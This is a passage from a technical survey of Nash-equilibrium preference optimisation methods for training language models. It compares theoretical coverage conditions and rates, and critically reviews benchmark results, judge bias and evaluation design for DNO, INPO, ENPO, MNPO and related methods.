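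### Self-play on a fixed dataset

Huang and colleagues replace unilateral coverage with a weaker condition in their analysis of iterative χPO, a form of self-play that collects no new labels. The algorithm first fits a preference model to the stored comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates a response, and the preference model estimates how often other responses would beat it. The algorithm then updates the policy, using these estimates as rewards and the same penalty as χPO. After the last round, it returns the average of all its policies.

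Self-play and online labelling can therefore be used separately. Iterative χPO uses self-play with existing labels, while online DPO can use new labels without self-play.

Ignoring logarithms, the guarantee for the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \lesssim \min_{C \ge 1} \left\{ \Delta_C(\hat\pi) + C\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \right\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored comparisons, $m$ is the number of unlabelled pairs drawn from the reference policy, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the implied rewards, as it did for χPO. The term $\Delta_C(\hat\pi)$ compares the best challenger to the learned policy overall with the best challenger whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most $C$. If the restricted challenger does nearly as well, the stored data can reveal almost any weakness the learned policy has.

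The data must cover an approximate best response to each policy the algorithm might return. This condition is weaker than unilateral coverage, which would require comparisons with every nonsensical string. Those comparisons aren't needed here, because a sensible response that the reference policy often generates is a stronger opponent.

The guarantee is consistent with the impossibility theorem. In the three-response example, C is the best challenger to most policies, and no response in the data can substitute for it. If the reference policy wrote C 10% of the time and split the rest evenly between A and B, a policy that always wrote C would have a chi-squared divergence of only 4.5. About 9% of the stored pairs would compare A with C, so a few hundred comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two problems. However, a developer can't verify the condition from the data alone, because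 it depends on how well the missing responses would do.

### What the KL penalty changes

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain a better offline rate with a simpler method. They fit a preference model to the stored comparisons and use its equilibrium as the policy, without allowing for uncertainty. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The data need to cover only the reference policy, not the equilibrium, so coverage is perfect when the stored responses come from the reference policy.

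Their target is the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, in which the equilibrium and every best reply are the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(f/\beta)$, where $f$ is a win rate between 0 and 1. All these policies therefore satisfy

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

Neither player can use a response that the reference policy never writes, because the penalty for doing so is infinite. In the three-response example, this rules out C. Both problems then have the same equilibrium, an even mix of A and B, and the learner doesn't need to know how C would perform.

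The choice of $\beta$ matters when the reference policy writes a response rarely rather than never. Suppose it writes C 1% of the time and A and B 49.5% each. Against an even mix of A and B, the best challenger under the penalty writes C only 4% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, but almost always when $\beta = 0.01$. With a weak penalty, it is therefore important again to know how rare responses perform.

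This cost appears in the guarantee. If the stored responses come from the reference policy and there are $M$ candidate preference models, Wu and colleagues' bound requires

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\beta}\left(e^{2/\beta} + \frac{4}{\beta^2}\,e^{8/\beta}\right)\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The part that depends on $\beta$ is about 95,000 when $\beta = 1$ and $2 \times 10^{39}$ when $\beta = 0.1$. The fast rate is real, but at the values of $\beta$ that developers commonly use, this guarantee has no practical force.

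Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, analyse nearly the same algorithm and remove the exponential factor, but they assume unilateral coverage. Their bound on the duality gap is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta^3}\right)\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}}{n}$$

with the first factor equal to 1,010 at $\beta = 0.1$. The gap shrinks as $1/n$ because the KL penalty makes the objective curved. A policy close to the equilibrium loses only about the square of its distance from it, so errors of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the win rates cost about $1/n$. The proof also uses the symmetry of the game. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, errors outside the cross cancel when one calculates how far the equilibrium moves.

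Zhang and colleagues' coverage constant, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$, measures how much two preference models that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere. It can therefore be far smaller than a ratio of probabilities if the models generalise well. But if the candidate models can treat each response separately, a response that the reference policy generates once in a million samples raises the constant to the order of a million. The formula no longer has the exponential factor, but it now relies on a demanding coverage assumption.

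They also replace the exact equilibrium calculation with self-play on the fitted model, using the same kind of penalised update as INPO. After $T$ rounds, the final policy's extra error is on the order of $1/(\beta\sqrt{T})$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and constants ignored, reducing this error to 0.01 takes a million rounds of exact updates, but no new labels.

### Avoiding uncertainty or seeking it out

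In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had earlier developed a pessimistic offline method and an online method that explores, also for the game with a KL penalty. The offline method keeps every preference model that fits the stored comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and scores each policy by its lowest result against any challenger under any of these models. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the data cover the equilibrium policy against every challenger.

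Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this condition. They cite a training run in which the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which would supply the data, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which would learn from it.

These figures are discouraging but not conclusive, because coverage in this theory also depends on how well the preference model generalises. In another of their tests, a preference model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 94.8% accurate on reasoning problems, although its training data contained few of them. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same comparisons was 87.8% accurate.

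Their online method needs no coverage in advance. Its main policy is the equilibrium of the preference model fitted so far. A second policy, called the enhancer, writes the responses whose results against the main policy are most uncertain. People or a judge label pairs of responses from the two policies, and the learner refits its model. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the eluder coefficient, a measure of how often the learner can mispredict new pairs given the pairs it has already seen.

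Finding the most uncertain policy is impractical for a language model, so in their experiment Ye and colleagues sampled four responses from the main policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the enhancer's response. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model won 17.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 9.4% with offline IPO. The online model also received new labels in every round, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from exploration.

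### Can the learner skip exploration?

Wu and colleagues' online method samples one response from the equilibrium of the fitted model and the other from the reference policy, without using an enhancer. Its total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, while Ye and colleagues' result implies growth of $\sqrt{T}$. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles $\log T$ but multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 100.

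The drawback is again a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. In simulations with six responses, Wu and colleagues found that their method did about as well as exploratory ones, though its shortfall was slightly larger in later rounds. They used $\beta = 1$, where the factor is only 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 22,000, so these simulations are weak evidence about typical settings.

Logarithmic growth does not require a KL penalty. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove that the total shortfall grows as $(\log T)^2$ for any strongly convex penalty (one with enough curvature everywhere). They assume that win rates depend on known features of the two responses, and that the available responses cover those features well. Nan and colleagues note that under a KL penalty this result still depends exponentially on $1/\beta$.

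For INPO, the exponential dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, INPO's gap stays above a fixed constant for all $T$ rounds whenever

$$4b(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

where $b$ is the number of samples per round. With $\delta = 0.1$, INPO can draw about 1.8 billion samples without success at $\beta = 0.01$, but only about 6,700 at $\beta = 0.02$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the bound is under four samples, which is no obstacle at all. As with passive online DPO, INPO may never sample the response that would expose its policy's weakness. The hard case is not typical of chat, since INPO clearly improved a Llama 3 model in Nan and colleagues' own experiments with $\beta = 0.0025$, where $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ is about $10^{43}$.

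### Sampling from the right challengers

Nan and colleagues' alternative, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a policy called the explorer. Each new pair contains one response from an earlier version of the policy and one from the explorer. The learner estimates how often each collected response beats the current policy, then updates the policy much as INPO does. An extra term keeps the update small by rewarding the new policy for giving high probability to responses that the current policy recently generated. XPO's extra term has the opposite sign and pushes the policy away from familiar responses, whereas ENPO relies on the explorer to move beyond them.

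To choose the next explorer, the algorithm looks for an alternative policy that is barely distinguishable from the current one on the collected pairs. It then picks the explorer whose responses would reveal the largest difference between the two. In the example where the reference policy rarely writes C, this explorer would write C more often, and the labels would show whether C beats A or B.

With this change, the total shortfall grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$. ENPO doesn't need an explicit preference model or an exact solution of the game, but it chooses the explorer by searching over pairs of policies, which is infeasible for a language model. The theoretical version also re-estimates every collected response's win rate in each round, so a hundred rounds would take about 26 million judgements. The average shortfall per round falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving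 it takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many judgements.

A second algorithm, BENPO, reduces the growth to $\log T$, also without the exponential factor. Like Ye and colleagues' method, it needs an explicit preference model and exact equilibrium calculations. The main difference is that BENPO searches for uncertain responses to each prompt, whereas their method chooses a whole enhancer policy at once.

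The table compares the guarantees. It ignores logarithms in the error rates, and $N$ is the number of new labels.

| Setting and method | Target | Coverage needed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, χPO | High reward under Bradley-Terry | The policy to be matched | Error $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Offline, iterative χPO | Original equilibrium | A near-best challenger to the learned policy | Error $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
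| Offline, pessimistic equilibrium | Penalised equilibrium | The equilibrium against every challenger | Error $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Offline, equilibrium of the fitted model | Penalised equilibrium | The reference policy, with factors up to $e^{8/\beta}$ | Error $1/n$ |
| Offline, equilibrium of the fitted model | Penalised equilibrium | The equilibrium against every challenger | Error $1/n$ |
| Online, main policy and enhancer | Penalised equilibrium | None in advance | Error $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
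| Online, greedy sampling | Penalised equilibrium | None in advance, with a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ | Total shortfall $\log T$ |
| Online, ENPO | Penalised equilibrium | None in advance | Total shortfall $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Online, BENPO | Penalised equilibrium | None in advance | Total shortfall $\log T$ |

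## Do Nash methods beat online methods that use a reward?

Nash methods usually beat offline DPO, but in most of those comparisons only the Nash method had fresh samples and new labels. The few comparisons with online reward-based methods give mixed results. In the most closely matched experiment, online IPO won 47% of comparisons with online DPO, while a stabilised relative of online IPO won 53%. These experiments don't show that any of the gains came from handling cyclic preferences.

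Nash methods differ from offline DPO in their training target, but also in where the responses come from, how many labels the learner gets and often who does the labelling. To isolate the effect of the equilibrium target, researchers need to give the Nash method and its baseline the same starting model, prompts, labeller and compute, and have both sample from their current policies. Online DPO is a suitable baseline because its loss assumes Bradley-Terry scores, so it optimizes a reward.

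### Results against offline DPO

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judges and opponents differ between studies, so only scores within a study are comparable.

| Nash method | Starting model | Judge | Nash method's score | Offline DPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical DNO, original | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.6% | 19.5% |
| Practical DNO, rebuilt | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | 45.3% | 37.0% |
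| Practical DNO, rebuilt | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 7.1% |
| SPPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | GPT-5-mini | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| INPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | GPT-5-mini | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | GPT-5-mini | 57.3% | 54.4% |

In the original DNO experiment by Rosset and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher, the rater, and the benchmark's opponent and judge. Imitating the teacher doesn't explain the gain, since supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, all written by GPT-4 Turbo, raised the starting model's score only from 10.8% to 11.6%.

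Another of their runs suggests that the sampling schedule mattered. They pooled the preference pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them for one epoch. The score fell from 22.6% to 18.6%, slightly below offline DPO. In a similar experiment by Tang and colleagues, pairs also lost most of their value when shuffled. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss and DNO used the DPO loss, so the effect doesn't depend on one loss function.

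The best-known DNO result, 33%, comes from a larger run with about 600,000 prompts and six rounds. Rosset and colleagues describe it as a gain of 26 points, but they subtract a starting score of 7% without length control from a final score with it. With length control applied to both scores, the gain is 22 points.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, compared several Nash methods on the same model. Their own method, MNPO, extends INPO by measuring the policy's movement from a weighted mix of several recent policies. The paper treats these policies as extra players in a game, but in the loss they act as extra reference policies, so they may help simply by making training steadier. Going from two players to three raised the AlpacaEval score from 54.3% to 57.3%, but a fourth added only 0.1 points.

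The study has no iterative DPO baseline, so it cannot show whether the Nash methods' lead over DPO comes from their target or from three rounds of new samples. The lead also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, MNPO scored 52.3% and INPO 48.0%, compared with 45.6% for DPO. SPPO scored 43.9%, below both DPO and the starting model, which scored 45.0%. Wu and colleagues tuned MNPO's weights on past policies but ran INPO with its published settings.

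Scores from separate papers are even harder to compare. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% for INPO, trained from a supervised Llama 3 8B model with an open-weight preference model as the labeller. They also cite 44.7% for SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference policy and doesn't seek an equilibrium, trained from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Because the starting models differ, we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

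### An independent reconstruction of DNO

Tsai and colleagues tested their reconstruction of practical DNO on two other models. Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3% over three successive rounds. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4% after three rounds.

DNO's lead over offline DPO depends on the opponent. It was 8.3 points against GPT-4o but only 3.8 points against GPT-4-0613, an older model. Against GPT-4-0613, offline DPO also scored higher than the first two rounds of DNO.

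They then changed parts of the procedure to see which mattered. The full procedure scored 43.9% in these runs, slightly less than in the main experiment.

| Llama 3.1 8B after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
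| Only pairs in which the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The version without teacher responses, a form of online DPO with several candidates per prompt, is the most relevant to the equilibrium question. It scored 37.0%, the same as offline DPO in the main experiment. The two runs used different data and amounts of training, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, a large part of practical DNO's advantage seems to have depended on text written by GPT-4o, which is unrelated to finding an equilibrium.

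The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model may start to repeat its old mistakes once they are no longer in its training data, but they didn't check the responses for this.

The other drops in score largely disappear without length control. Removing the teacher's responses lowers the score by 6.9 points with length control and by 0.9 without it. Always making the teacher the winner slightly raises the score without length control. The full procedure also produced the longest responses, and nobody has checked that length control works for responses this long.

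Two settings mattered much less. Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt gave scores between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. Varying the minimum rating gap between winner and loser from one point to five gave scores between 36.6% and 39.0%. The strictest rule left only 1,815 pairs, compared with 148,764 for the loosest, yet scored 1.5 points higher. Each of these runs had a limit of 2,000 updates per round, so the run with the loosest rule couldn't make full use of its data.

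Models other than GPT-4o can do the rating. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o, and with Mistral Large as the rater, the Mistral model kept 82%. However, the researchers had no record of which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs. The main procedure needed about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

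The study has no usable online baseline. Its online DPO run scored 29.9% and its SPPO run 31.3%, both below the untrained model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for these methods, trying two values, and draw no conclusions from the results. Switching between the two learning rates changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points, more than most gaps between methods in this field, so tuning can easily decide such comparisons.

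Each configuration also had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. All the experiments date from 2024, and nobody has repeated them on newer models. The reconstruction shows that practical DNO works on other models but doesn't explain why.

### Results against online reward-based training

The next table compares Nash methods with baselines that also sampled during training. The first four results are head-to-head win rates. The last two are AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, with the baseline's score in brackets.

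| Nash method | Starting model | Judge | Online baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | T5X-L | PaLM 2 Large | RLHF | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, best setting | T5X-L | PaLM 2 Large | RLHF | 59.8% |
| Online IPO | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Online DPO | 47.2% |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Online DPO | 53.4% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | XPO | 45.8% (40.8%) |
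| Practical ENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | XPO | 47.9% (40.8%) |

The original Nash-MD experiment, on summarization, is the oldest of these. The Nash methods trained with a preference model, and RLHF trained with a reward model of the same size, built from the same human comparisons. Every policy trained for 10,000 steps. The preference model was slightly more accurate on test data (about 78% versus 76%), which may have given the Nash methods a small advantage.

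Nash-MD was tested against RLHF at six settings, which differed in how much of the reference policy they mixed into the opponent. From the least to the most, they won 59.8%, 51.9%, 56.1%, 50.1%, 43.6% and 28.4% of comparisons. The same judge ranked the settings and measured the final result, so 59.8% probably overstates the advantage. The researchers regarded the test as a demonstration of the method, not as proof that it beats RLHF.

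The experiment does give a reason to let the opponent improve. Against the starting model, a policy trained only to beat that model won 94% of comparisons, and plain self-play won 98%. Against RLHF, the policy trained with the fixed opponent won 15%. It may have learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes about that one opponent.

Tiapkin and colleagues ran the most closely matched comparison. Online DPO, online IPO and Nash Prox all started from the same fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, drew prompts from the same collection and used the same two-billion-parameter judge for labels. A different, much larger model judged the results. Online IPO lost slightly to online DPO. Because online IPO is self-play on the penalised preference game, it should have won if the equilibrium target were enough to improve the model.

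Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time, although both are designed to find the same equilibrium. The main difference is Nash Prox's extra penalty, so the gain seems to come from steadier training. Tiapkin and colleagues didn't report results for online DPO with the same penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether Nash Prox would still win if both methods had it.

The 99.9% confidence interval around Nash Prox's 53.4% is ±1.7 points, which is what one would expect from about 9,000 comparisons between two fixed models. It probably doesn't include the variation from retraining them, so the 3.4-point lead is less certain than it looks.

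Nan and colleagues report the largest gap on a chat benchmark. They trained each method three times, each time for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with labels from one reward model. INPO scored five points more than XPO, the online DPO method with an optimism term, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. INPO also led by 5.5 points on Arena-Hard.

The equilibrium target probably doesn't explain this gap. The labels came from a reward model, so they couldn't contain cycles, and the two targets differ only through the KL penalty. The methods also sampled differently. INPO drew eight responses per prompt from its current policy, while XPO drew eight from its current policy and eight from the reference policy, which never improved. Plain online DPO, with all its responses from the current policy, would have been a cleaner baseline.

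Practical ENPO scored 2.1 points more than INPO, but only after a search over step sizes. At the default step size, INPO led by 1.5 points. ENPO's main advantage was its tolerance of large steps. At the largest step size, it had its best score, 47.9%, while INPO fell to 26.8%, below the untrained model's 28.6%. Either ENPO's exploration or its extra term that keeps updates small could explain this. Nan and colleagues tested four step sizes for both Nash methods but list only one setting for XPO. They report that ENPO also wins when the methods use equal compute.

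### How much do the judges affect the scores?

Model judges tend to prefer text like their own, which is a problem when the same model also helps with training. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who measured this bias in judging models trained on synthetic data. It averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the training data itself, and 3–9% when another model in the same family had. These figures come from other experiments, so one can't simply subtract them from DNO's scores.

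GPT-4o wrote the winning response in 23–67% of the DNO reconstruction's training pairs, depending on the round, so part of the measured improvement may come from the model becoming more like GPT-4o. The run with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6, but the difference doesn't show how large this bias is, because GPT-4o may also be a better rater.

One method's apparent advantage over another can depend on the judge. Wu and colleagues had three judges score the same methods, with three runs for each score.

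| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| DPO | 48.3% | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| INPO | 49.3% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| MNPO | 54.1% | 49.2% | 57.2% |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods vary. MNPO leads INPO by 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and 1.0 with GPT-5-mini. INPO's lead over DPO instead grows from 1.0 points with GPT-4 Turbo to 3.9 with GPT-4.1. A paper that used only one judge could therefore report a large or a small gain from the same method.

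AlpacaEval is also easy to exploit. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who wrote a single response designed to manipulate the judge. Giving this response to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of quality, though this doesn't mean that Nash methods exploit the judge in the same way.

Even honestly reported scores can give a misleading picture of a model's ability. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one version of the nine-billion-parameter MNPO model scored 59.6% on AlpacaEval, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 62.2% and about twice Llama 3.3 70B's 29.4%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, it scored 51.2%, below both Llama 3.3 70B (59.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (77.6%).

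Results for the largest DNO run also differed by benchmark. Its AlpacaEval score tripled, while its MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97 out of 10. In the smaller DNO run, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, even though the average over six academic benchmarks rose. Longer responses may account for part of the gains on chat benchmarks. In the reconstruction, Mistral's average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

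### What would a test of the equilibrium look like?

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent, so it favors the policy that does best against that opponent over one that at least ties with every opponent. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, for example, the equilibrium policy ties with every opponent, while a policy that always writes A does better or worse depending on the opponent.

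| Opponent | Always A | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes B | 90% | 50% |
| Writes A, B and C equally often | 60% | 50% |
| Always writes C | 40% | 50% |

A benchmark that used either of the first two opponents would rank the equilibrium lower, and only the third would reveal its advantage. A better test would train a new challenger against each trained policy and record how often the challenger wins, which estimates the duality gap.

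The training labels must also be able to contain cycles. Nan and colleagues and the main MNPO experiment used labels from single reward models, which can't produce cycles. Another version of MNPO uses three reward models, each training its own policy. The reward models' rankings can conflict, which brings this version closer to the disagreements that motivate Nash methods. But Wu and colleagues evaluated each policy with a single judge, which doesn't measure how well the policy balances the three sets of preferences. This version also lacks a convergence guarantee, because the game is no longer zero-sum.

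Tiapkin and colleagues did use a judge that compares pairs, so their labels could contain cycles, but their final results show no sign of a cycle between the trained policies. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time, and online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. Given these two numbers, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that Nash Prox should beat online IPO 56.2% of the time, and it did so 56.3% of the time. A single score for each policy therefore describes the results almost exactly. Cycles could still exist on individual prompts, because averaging over many prompts can hide them.

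They also ran a simulation in which the preferences couldn't fit any Bradley-Terry model. Each prompt was a random matrix setting how often each action beat every other, and the score was the distance from the penalised equilibrium. Online DPO diverged, while Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium on average over 25 runs. The choice of target matters under such preferences. But the simulation measured only the quantity that Nash methods try to reduce, and it contained no text, so it can't show how often the difference matters to users.

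Every language-model score in this section's tables comes from a model judge, which may prefer its own style. Human judges would avoid that bias. Guo and colleagues used human judges to compare online with offline DPO, but Tsai and colleagues list the lack of human judgements as a limitation of their study.
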